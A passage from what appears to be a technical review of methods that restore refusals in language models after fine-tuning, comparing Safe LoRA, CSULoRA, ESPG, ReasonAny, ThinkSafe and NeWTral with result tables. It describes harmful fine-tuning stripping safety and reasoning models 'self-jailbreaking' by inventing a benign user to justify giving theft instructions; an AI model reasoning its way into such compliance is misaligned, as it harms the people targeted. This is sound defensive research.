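| Model | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: fine-tuned | Unsafe: Safe LoRA | Unsafe: SafeMERGE | Mathematics: fine-tuned, Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 27.4%, 26.2%, 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 78.2%, 77.9%, 78.5% |
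| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 70.1%, 74.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 77.0%, 78.1%, 78.4% |

Safe LoRA recovered a little over three quarters of the lost safety in the Llama models but only 42% in Qwen2 and 34% in Qwen2.5. SafeMERGE recovered 89% in Llama 2 and made the other three models safer than they were originally. This was possible because its safety adapter contains new safety training, whereas a projection can at best restore a model's original safety. The pattern was similar for models trained on medical questions and on three sets of telecommunications material.

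RESTA preserved less of what the models had learned. It lowered Qwen2.5's mathematics score from 77.0% to 56.3%, almost back to the original 54.6%. Merging the whole fine-tuned model with the aligned one gave 65.7%. Farn and colleagues found that averaging barely reduced performance on their tasks, so the effect of a smaller update seems to vary a good deal between tasks.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting updates by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. Llama 3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1%, far below both the original and fine-tuned models, and its unsafe rate was 17.4% instead of 8.8%. This is evidence against the distance measure that SPLoRA uses, but SPLoRA deletes updates instead of blending them, and no one has compared the two methods on the same models.

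Like most researchers in this area, Djuhera and colleagues tuned their settings on the same prompts they used for testing. They repeated the search for one model with separate validation prompts and found nearly the same threshold. A second judge, ShieldGemma, produced similar unsafe rates. Djuhera and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, a likely side effect of an adapter trained only to give safe answers, and they excluded jailbreaks.

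### CSULoRA

Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and SafeMERGE all use a cut-off to decide which updates to change. *CSULoRA* (short for "closest safe update"; Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts every update by an amount that depends on the update's contents. It also avoids the problem with the exact projection formula by keeping only V's leading directions.

They apply singular value decomposition to V and keep enough directions to account for 95% of the sum of its squared singular values. Doing this for both outputs and inputs gives two true projections, P_L and P_R. Each update then splits into four parts: one inside the chosen directions on both sides (P_LΔWP_R), two inside them on only one side, and one outside them on both.

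CSULoRA keeps the first part unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

γ = R / (R + E)

where E is the squared length of that part, and R is the squared length of the first part plus 5% of the squared length of the whole update. This is the solution to an optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against a penalty on everything outside the chosen directions. A small outside part survives almost intact, while one that dominates the update shrinks heavily, though never to less than about 5% of its size.

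With V = diag(0.2, 0.1), the first direction accounts for only 80% of the total, so CSULoRA keeps both directions and leaves the update unchanged. With V = diag(0.2, 0.04), the first direction accounts for 96%, so CSULoRA keeps only that one. An update of diag(1, 1) then has an inside part of diag(1, 0) and an outside part of diag(0, 1). Since R = 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.1 and E = 1, γ = 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52, and the corrected update is diag(1, 0.52). A true projection would give diag(1, 0), and Safe LoRA's fast matrix would give about diag(0.196, 0.008).

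Finally, CSULoRA finds the closest matrix with the adapter's original rank, so the owner can use the result like any other LoRA adapter.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. They measured attack success on AdvBench by searching for refusal phrases, and task performance by the average of four IFEval scores:

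| Repair | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success | Llama 3.2 3B: task | Gemma 3 4B: attack success | Gemma 3 4B: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

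CSULoRA was the only method that made both models safe without undoing what they had learned, though Llama kept only about 60% of its gain from fine-tuning. RESTA also restored most refusals, but it left both models worse at following instructions than they were before fine-tuning.

The comparison is less fair to Safe LoRA and SPLoRA. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default settings, a threshold of 0.5 for Safe LoRA and ten deletions for SPLoRA, which may have been too weak for an adapter that changed more than a hundred matrices. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama at the same threshold, which fits the sensitivity found on Mistral. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA on adapters for several professions. They blame a deeper problem, which is that each profession's adapter needs a different correction.

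All the CSULoRA results come from one random seed, and the team did not measure over-refusal. They also did not compare CSULoRA with averaging, which shrinks every part of an update equally, so it is unclear how much of CSULoRA's advantage comes from choosing directions with V and how much comes from making the update smaller.

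## Restoring refusals in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought, called a trace, before its final answer. Developers usually make one by training an existing model on long worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming, by rewarding correct answers, or both. This training can weaken refusals even when none of the material is harmful. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful prompts to reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and judged only the final answers. The attack success rate was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models made from them. One of these reasoning models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples.

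### Why these models are harder to repair

A reasoning model's own reasoning can lead it to comply with a harmful request instead of refusing. One model, asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, suggested in its trace that the user might be a security professional, although nothing in the prompt indicated this, and then gave the instructions. Yong and Bach found that reasoning like this led to 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. The models could still recognize harm when asked directly, classifying 95% to 99% of the same prompts as unsafe.

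Whether a chat model refuses is largely determined by its first few words, whereas a reasoning model can switch between refusing and complying anywhere in its reasoning trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that refusal varies much less when the trace is held fixed, so it isn't fully determined before the reasoning starts. A safety vector that makes a model more likely to open with a refusal may therefore not be enough to restore refusals in reasoning models.

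The size of the weight update is another difficulty. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that learning to reason takes longer training and larger weight changes than learning to follow instructions, and that methods which restrict the update, such as Safe LoRA, often fail for this reason. Large changes also make adding a safety vector less reliable. RESTA's usual coefficient could be too small for such a model, while EnchTable, which scales its vector to the length of the update, could make too large a correction. But size can't explain everything, since s1.1 lost most of its refusals after training on only 1,000 examples.

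### Measuring harm in the trace and the answer

A model can set out harmful instructions in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Users of an open-weight model can usually read both. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, therefore use three versions of the unsafe rate:

- **Ans** judges only the final answer.
- **Any** judges the trace and the answer separately, and counts the response as unsafe if either is.
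- **Full** judges the whole output at once.

They tested Qwen3, which can run with its reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the Ans rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model, the largest increase of the four sizes tested. In the 8B model, the rate rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance. The Any rate rose by 5 to 13 points in all four sizes. The weights are identical in both modes, so someone who tests a repaired model only with reasoning off may miss some of the remaining harm.

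Missing answers can also make a reasoning model look safer than it is. VibeThinker-3B, a small model built for mathematics and programming, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the prompts in one safety benchmark. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused those prompts.

### ESPG

Latif and colleagues' repair, ESPG, combines evolution strategies with a "post-training guardrail". It retrains the model but needs no gradients. Each round works as follows:

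1. Make 30 copies of the model and add random noise to each one's weights.
2. Have the copies respond to training prompts from a set of 15 harmful and 15 harmless ones, with a system prompt that tells them to refuse harmful requests. This is the guardrail.
3. Have another language model score the responses.
4. Move the weights towards the noise that earned high scores, and pull them slightly back towards the original reasoning model.

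If θ is the current weights, θ₀ the original ones and g the direction from the scores, the update is

new θ = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ₀)

where α sets the size of the step and λ the strength of the pull. This last term does gradually what averaging with an earlier model does in one step, but here the earlier model is the one with the reasoning ability, not the one with the refusals.

For harmful prompts, the answer makes up 75% of the score and the reasoning trace 25%. A perfect refusal after a completely harmful trace still scores 0.75 out of 1, so training mainly rewards safe answers.

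The team applied ESPG to VibeThinker-3B and tested it without the guardrail on 200 other harmful prompts, with eight responses to each:

| Model | Unsafe, Full | Unsafe, Ans | Mathematics (MATH-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before reasoning training | 10.5% | 12.3% | – |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 16.6% | 93.0% |
| ESPG without the pull | 13.8% | 14.9% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 10.4% | 92.5% |
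| GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 15.2% | 16.4% | 88.0% |

ESPG reversed the whole increase in the Full rate, with a recovery fraction of about 1.1, and the model solved one fewer of the 200 mathematics problems. The pull towards the original weights seems important, because the version without it achieved much less. The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence, because GRPO used different training prompts and a different budget.

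The result comes from one model and one training run. Earlier runs had used the same test prompts, and the model that scored the training responses also judged the test responses. Latif and colleagues did not test separately for over-refusal, though the training rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts.

### ReasonAny

*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses weight arithmetic to merge a reasoning model with a safety-tuned model from the same family. The safety-tuned model is an instruct model with extra training on refusals, so subtracting the base model's weights from its weights gives a chat vector that also includes the effects of that extra training.

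ReasonAny chooses individual weights by their gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's loss:

1. Subtract the base model from the reasoning model and from the safety-tuned model to get two vectors.
2. Run the reasoning model on 100 mathematics examples and select the 5% of weights with the smallest average gradients.
3. Run the safety-tuned model on 100 safety examples and select the 5% with the largest.
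4. Discard any weight that is in both selections.
5. Add the selected entries of both vectors to the base model at full strength. All other weights keep their base values.

Choosing the entries with the smallest gradients for reasoning goes against most methods, which assume that important weights have large gradients. Yang and colleagues tested the choice by adding only part of the reasoning vector to Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the 10% of entries with the smallest gradients gave a score of 83.2% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, while adding the 10% with the largest made performance collapse. The reason is unclear. A small gradient can mean either that a weight hardly matters or that training has already found a good value for it.

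Linear merging, by contrast, averages every weight. In the earlier two-weight example, the aligned model is at (1.5, 1.8). If a reasoning model is at (1.3, 2.4), linear merging gives (1.4, 2.1), which contains half of each model's change from the base. If ReasonAny selects the first weight for safety and the second for reasoning, it gives (1.5, 2.4), which keeps each selected change in full.

The main 14B test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had trained on the worked solutions of its much larger R1 model. In the table, AIME is a competition with 30 difficult problems, and HarmBench gives the attack success rate:

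| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned model | 75.74% | 76.6% | 20.0% | 6% |
| Reasoning model | 86.43% | 92.4% | 63.3% | 21% |
| Linear merging | 50.57% | 80.8% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Task arithmetic, coefficients of 0.3 | 81.96% | 81.0% | 36.7% | 9% |
| ReasonAny | 85.44% | 83.2% | 46.7% | 3% |

ReasonAny made the reasoning model safer than the safety-tuned one on HarmBench and kept nearly all of its GSM8K score, but performance dropped more on harder problems. The merged model solved 14 AIME problems, compared with 19 for the reasoning model. With a 32B model, the HarmBench score fell from 26% to 4% and the AIME score from 73.3% to 56.7%.

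GSM8K exaggerates ReasonAny's advantage over linear merging. The linear merge scored 50.57% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems but 80.8% on the much harder MATH-500, so it probably failed many easy questions for a reason other than poor mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers. The choice of coefficients also favours ReasonAny. Yang and colleagues tried several values for ReasonAny and found that higher ones worked better, but they tested task arithmetic only at 0.3.

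Some merges of the 7B models appeared safe only because they had stopped working. One made with DARE had an attack success rate of 0% on HarmBench, but its output was gibberish and it solved 0.5% of GSM8K problems.

Some of the paper's 7B and Llama results are probably copying errors. Many of the reasoning and knowledge scores for merges with a safety-tuned model are identical to those for merges with a medical model, although the two sets of merged models should have different weights. Yang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

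### Safety training in a LoRA adapter

Safety training can restore refusals in a reasoning model, but it often damages the reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that confining the training to a LoRA adapter avoids most of this damage. They trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. The adapters made the models about as safe as training all the weights did, while scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. Scores dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the 14B model's in programming.

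A rank-one change was enough. In the 14B model, changing one of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer worked well, and changing it in only 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well if those layers were in the middle. Training all the weights spread the change over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think most of those changes do nothing for safety and interfere with reasoning.

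They support this with a proof for a simple linear model. Let r be the adapter's rank, s the rank that the safety task needs, and d the number of directions over which the original ability is spread. If r is at least s, then, apart from a small remainder,

loss on the original task ≤ C × (r − s) / d

where C is the loss of a model that always predicts zero. With r = 4, s = 1 and d = 60, the loss is at most 5% of C. With d = 3, the limit is C itself and guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on perpendicular directions in the input, which is doubtful for a request to write malware, where the model needs its programming ability to understand what it should refuse.

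Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, provide a useful check with s1.1 7B. They compared training on a standard set of refusals with training on the same refusals after s1.1 had rephrased them in its own words:

| Model | Safe responses | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, before reasoning training | 82.8% | 40.2% |
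| s1.1 7B | 38.3% | 57.8% |
| All weights, standard refusals | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| All weights, rephrased refusals | 96.3% | 48.7% |
| LoRA on a compressed model, rephrased refusals | 98.7% | 59.2% |

Training an adapter on the rephrased refusals gave slightly better safety than full training, with no loss of reasoning. The team also trained an adapter on the standard refusals, but three of its four safety scores and two of its four reasoning scores are identical to those of the untrained s1.1. The fourth safety score is slightly worse. The adapter may not have been active in the tests with identical scores.

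LoRA does not prevent every side effect. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of short, fixed refusals to train an adapter for DeepSeek's 8B model, but put it in the attention layers instead of the feed-forward layers. The average reasoning score fell from 67.7% to 62.9%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 50%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure over-refusal, so their adapters may have the same problem.

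### Moving the adapter to another reasoning model

An adapter is a weight difference, so one could add it to any model with matching layers. If this worked, a developer could train one safety adapter and use it for every reasoning model made from the same base. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a separate adapter for each model and did not try reusing one across models.

The update from a rank-one adapter is the product of a column b and a row a. It adds b to a layer's output in proportion to how strongly the layer's input points along a. In the model the adapter was trained on, a presumably responds to something about harmful requests and b pushes towards refusal. The adapter can work in another model only if both directions have roughly the same meaning there.

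Moving an adapter between reasoning models is most promising when both were trained briefly from the same aligned model. The distance between the models probably matters, since vectors from early OLMo checkpoints damaged later ones. Models that share a name and size may still not be close. DeepSeek built its 14B distilled model on the general Qwen2.5 14B, but its 7B model on Qwen2.5-Math, which had much more training in mathematics. An adapter is easy to move, so a developer can try it, but the test should cover reasoning traces as well as answers.

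### Comparison with retraining

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, trains a reasoning model on its own refusals. Before each harmful prompt, they tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes a reasoning trace and a refusal, and a safety classifier removes any unsafe responses. They also collect the model's normal responses to harmless prompts. Finally, they train a LoRA adapter on both sets without the added instruction.

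On Qwen3 4B, ThinkSafe lowered the harmful response rate on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6% and raised average reasoning from 74.5% to 77.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. It was less effective on DeepSeek's distilled models, two of which also appear in the ReasonAny experiments:

| Model | Repair | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
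|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ReasonAny | 46% | 8% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ThinkSafe | 57.0% | 40.2% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ReasonAny | 30% | 2% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ThinkSafe | 52.3% | 27.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% |

The papers used different judges and settings, so only the changes within a row are informative. ReasonAny restored most refusals but removed about half of the model's ability on difficult mathematics. ThinkSafe preserved mathematical ability, but the model still gave many harmful answers. ThinkSafe relies on the model's remaining ability to refuse, and the distilled models may have had less safety training.

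Developers who control the original reasoning training can more simply add safety examples to it. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the combined set. The new model refused over 95% of harmful prompts and reasoned as well as s1.1. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an attempt to justify the request, but the model refused anyway.

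Very small safety datasets are riskier when the safety training comes after the reasoning training. Xie and colleagues raised s1.1's share of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2% with only ten examples, but the model then answered 30.2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, whereas it had answered all of them before.

Retraining is the better choice for most owners who can train an adapter, because it can teach the model to reason safely, and the training data can include harmless examples to limit over-refusal. It can also be quick. ThinkSafe took about three hours on two H100 GPUs for Qwen3 0.6B, including data generation. ReasonAny needs no training run, but it requires gradients for every weight in two models, so it may use more memory than training a small adapter.

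Weight arithmetic is worth trying when the owner already has a safe model from the same base but has no suitable safety data or cannot train. It suits a model whose users need reliable refusals more than top scores on difficult problems. Plain task arithmetic is a sensible starting point because it needs only the weights. In the 14B test, it more than halved the attack success rate, but the resulting model failed eight of the 19 AIME problems that the reasoning model had solved.

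## Whether one safety direction serves every model

Using one precomputed safety vector or projection on many models relies on two assumptions. The first is that safety has its own directions in weight space, so a repair can change refusals without affecting other abilities. The second is that these directions are the same across fine-tuned models. Safe LoRA and its variants depend on both assumptions because they take their directions from a single pair of models and use them to decide which parts of any update to keep. RESTA depends mainly on the second because it adds the same vector to every model fine-tuned from the same original model.

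### Whether safety has its own directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the first assumption on three Qwen2.5 and two Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They computed each model's chat vector and ranked its directions by how much of the vector they account for, using singular value decomposition. If the columns of U are the first k directions, any later fine-tuning update ΔW splits into two parts:

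parallel part = UUᵀΔW

orthogonal part = ΔW − UUᵀΔW

They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems, 4,000 harmful questions and answers, or a mixture that was 20% harmful. Each time, they added only one part of the update back to the aligned model. As controls, they repeated the split with randomly chosen directions from the chat vector and with the leading directions of a random matrix.

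The useful and harmful updates were spread evenly over all these directions, so half of the directions held about half of an update's squared length, whether they came from alignment or from the random matrix. The resulting models behaved differently, however. The table shows the results when the team kept the parallel part for half of the directions. Mathematics is accuracy on GSM8K after the useful training, and harmfulness is the average AdvBench score, from 1 to 5, after the harmful training.

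| Model | Mathematics: aligned, whole update | Mathematics: alignment half, random half | Harmfulness: aligned, whole update | Harmfulness: alignment half, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51, 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55%, 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92, 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 65%, 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81, 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 76%, 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66, 1.48 |
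| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26%, 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61, 2.15 |

The alignment directions made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did. This casts doubt on Safe LoRA, which treats the part of an update inside the alignment directions as safe. In these tests, that part did more harm than a random part of the same size.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, and that the directions have no special connection to safety. Their scores suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. On average, the alignment half delivered 47% of the improvement in mathematics, compared with 35% for the random half. For harmfulness, the figures were 54% and 30%, an advantage about twice as large. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for harm than for mathematics, although the differences in mathematics are only one to three points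 and could partly be noise.

In a more practical test on mixed data, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together as the team removed more directions from the update. Removing the leading alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones and reduced harm by about the same amount. If the harm lay in the alignment directions, removing them should have made the model safer with little loss of accuracy. However, some of the published scores for mixed data look like copying errors. For Llama 2 7B, both controls have exactly the same harmfulness scores at 25% and 50% of the directions as in the purely harmful experiment, although the two models were trained differently.

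### Looking for a safety subspace elsewhere

Safety could still have its own directions somewhere outside the leading part of the chat vector. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with each other. For each update, they kept enough leading directions to account for a chosen share of its squared length. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the directions for two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, the overlap is

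overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one set contains the other. Two random sets of ten directions in a 100-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.1.

All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was never the largest in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, these two updates should share it, since alignment training builds refusals and harmful training removes them.

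The training setup could explain part of this. The team produced the useful and harmful updates with the same recipe and from the same starting weights, whereas Meta or Alibaba produced the alignment update with a different recipe. But when the team made its own safety-trained models by training the base models on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the update from mathematics training than with the one from harmful training.

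The last experiment compared the models' internal activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The leading directions overlapped heavily, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics prompts. This doesn't rule out a separate refusal direction, because two groups of prompts can vary along the same leading directions and still differ consistently along a minor one, which might be what triggers refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusals in a given model, and dispute only the stronger claim that a stable set of directions encodes safety and nothing else.

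Unlike most researchers in this area, they checked for over-refusal. In the two Qwen models they checked, refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6% and general knowledge scores barely changed, so neither over-refusal nor lost knowledge explains the changes in harmfulness. The pattern also held when they changed one layer at a time and when they used preference training for safety. The main limits are that all the models are small and that mathematics was the only useful task.

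*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 2 on Alpaca and, during training, compares the gradient direction that most quickly improves the useful task with the one that most quickly makes the model harmful. The two appear to be positively aligned, so a step that helps with ordinary instructions also tends to weaken safety. This would help explain why training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

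### Whether the same correction fits different models

To test the second assumption, one needs to know the right correction for several fine-tuned models and compare them. Arazzi and colleagues did this with LoRA adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law, finance and chemistry. For each field they trained adapters on specialist data alone, and matching adapters on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first kind from the second gives a correction for that field:

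correction = safe adapter − unsafe adapter

Arazzi and colleagues made 5,488 comparisons between the corrections for different fields, covering every pair of fields in all 196 adapted matrices of Qwen2.5 7B. The average cosine similarity was 0.028, and all values were between -0.30 and 0.30. An unsafe adapter and its own safe version had an average cosine similarity of 0.207. The change that makes a medical adapter safe therefore points in a very different direction from the one that makes a legal adapter safe. They conclude that no fixed direction can repair all the adapters.

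The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose every correction has the same length and consists of a shared part and a part specific to its field, with all these parts perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two corrections then equals the shared part's squared length divided by the whole correction's squared length. A cosine of 0.028 therefore means the shared part is √0.028, or about 17%, as long as the whole correction. In matrices this large, unrelated directions would have a cosine much closer to zero, so a small shared part probably exists.

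Matching a small part of the true correction could be enough to change behaviour. One of the team's networks moves an adapter less than a quarter of the distance to its safe version, and the step has a cosine of 0.10 with the true correction. The network still cut the unsafe rate of Gemma 2 9B from 63.0% to 11.9%. Many different weight changes evidently produce refusals, so a correction can work without resembling the one that a particular training run produced.

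The corrections also include differences unrelated to safety. If two adapters have equal length and a cosine of 0.207, the difference between them is about 1.26 times as long as either one. A few safety examples are unlikely to account for all of that difference. Two training runs on the same data can end at quite different weights, and the training here was apparently very long. It could run for up to 500 epochs and stopped early only after five checks, 50 epochs apart, showed no improvement. If an epoch means one pass over the data, each adapter was trained on its data at least 250 times.

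The missing control is a second correction for the same field, computed from fresh training runs. If two corrections for medicine also had a cosine near 0.03, the low figure would reflect variation between runs and would be weak evidence that medicine and law need different repairs.

### A correction that depends on the adapter

Arazzi and colleagues built NeWTral ("neural weight translation"), a system that computes a new correction for each adapter. They trained it on pairs of unsafe and safe adapters to convert an unsafe adapter's weights into safer ones. Someone who downloads an adapter can then repair it without any training data. NeWTral needs separate training for each base model because the sizes and meanings of the weights differ between models.

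It combines two networks. The cautious one makes small changes and preserves nearly all of the adapter's expertise, but it leaves more harmful answers. The aggressive one makes large changes. A third, much smaller network looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its average and spread, and chooses a number g between 0 and 1:

repaired matrix = (1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version

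The aggressive network made adapters safer by replacing them with nearly the same adapter every time. Its outputs for different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.909, compared with 0.085 for the real safe adapters. Using nearly the same replacement for every adapter can therefore make them all much safer, but here it also removed much of their expertise.

Across seven models from four families, NeWTral lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. The rate after repair ranged from about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 23% for Qwen2.5 72B. The repaired models kept 88% fidelity, which measures how closely their answers to harmless questions resemble those of the unrepaired specialists. Accuracy on those questions fell by 3.7 points on average.

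The team also compared NeWTral with methods that use a fixed reference. SPLoRA and CSULoRA started from instruction-tuned models and the others from base models, so their starting rates differ:

| Method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Share removed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 71.39% | 53.71% | 25% | 66% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA (SPLoRA) | 54.14% | 46.78% | 14% | 73% |
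| CSULoRA | 54.14% | 43.63% | 19% | 68% |
| NeWTral | 71.39% | 10.46% | 85% | 87% |
| Training with safety data from the start | 71.39% | 2.00% | 97% | 88% |

Arazzi and colleagues attribute the weak results of the three older methods to the lack of a common safety direction, but that can't be the whole explanation. They gave Safe LoRA a reference suited to the adapter, the safe adapter for the same field, and it still left attack success above 50%. The settings probably matter too, since Safe LoRA is very sensitive to its threshold and SPLoRA deleted only 20% of the updates in this test.

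### What the base-model design changes

The main NeWTral tests put adapters on base models, which have no refusals to lose. Arazzi and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that any refusals after the repair must come from the repair. NeWTral is therefore adding refusals rather than restoring them. Its 70% starting rate doesn't measure damage from fine-tuning, and its results are not recovery fractions like those compared earlier in this report.

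RESTA starts from an aligned model and assumes that fine-tuning removes some amount λ of one safety vector S. If so, the ideal corrections for two tasks would both be multiples of S, with a cosine of 1. The cosine between real corrections would be lower, but they could still be much more similar than corrections for base models, where each adapter has to learn to refuse from scratch. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one vector to restore most refusals after five kinds of fine-tuning, which would be surprising if each task needed an unrelated correction.

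NeWTral's own results also suggest that something carries over between fields. The team retrained it with one field left out and then tested it on that field, for three fields and four models. According to one of the judges, the rate of harmful answers was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than with full training. A system trained on seven fields could not do this well on an eighth if the corrections had nothing in common. They may share a rule for computing a correction from an adapter's weights, which a single fixed vector could not express.

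The correction worked much less well on adapters made by other people. Across 14 adapters from a public repository, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got slightly worse. Out of 1,000 responses, 207 changed from harmful to safe, while 61 changed from safe to harmful. A publisher who knows how the correction works can also make an adapter that defeats it.

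### Evidence that safety is separate

Other researchers have found that safety training can leave general abilities almost untouched, and some of them explain this by a separate subspace. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three aligned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and no other data. They either trained all the weights or used a LoRA adapter:

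| Model | Training | Jailbreak success | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All weights | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All weights | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found similar results for reasoning models. To explain the finding, Mou and colleagues compared the eight leading input directions of the safety update with those of the original weights. The largest cosine between them was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. Adapters for finance and programming were closer to the original directions than the safety adapter was, and they damaged general abilities more.

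These numbers show less separation than the word "orthogonal" suggests. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such values would be around 0.04. A result below 0.1 therefore means that the LoRA update overlaps with the eight leading directions little more than chance would predict. It doesn't show how the update relates to the other 4,088 directions. LoRA also limits the update's rank in advance, so the low rank isn't a discovery about safety.

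The clearer finding is that full training changes the model along its most important directions, while LoRA mostly avoids them. Whether an update interferes with other abilities also depends on the layer's inputs. An update ΔW has no effect on an input x if ΔWx = 0, so ordinary prompts avoid interference only if they produce little activity along the update's input directions. Mou and colleagues have some evidence of this. Compared with full training, their LoRA update changed the models' internal activity less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

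Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired fine-tuned models with a single example, a request to bypass security checks and a polite refusal. They chose the example with an algorithm that searched 256 candidates, and trained on it for ten epochs. The table gives attack success rates:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
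| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair hardly changed performance on the tasks Zhang and colleagues tested, such as writing database queries. They attribute the repair's success to the gradient from the refusal, which is low-rank and points almost opposite to the gradient from harmful training.

Both properties follow partly from the setup. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one rank-one term per token, so a short example can only give a low-rank gradient. Training a model to refuse a type of request also naturally works against training it to comply. The experiment doesn't show that one fixed correction fits every model. It used the same example each time, but the gradient depended on each model's weights, so the resulting changes could have been quite different.

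### The choice of coordinates

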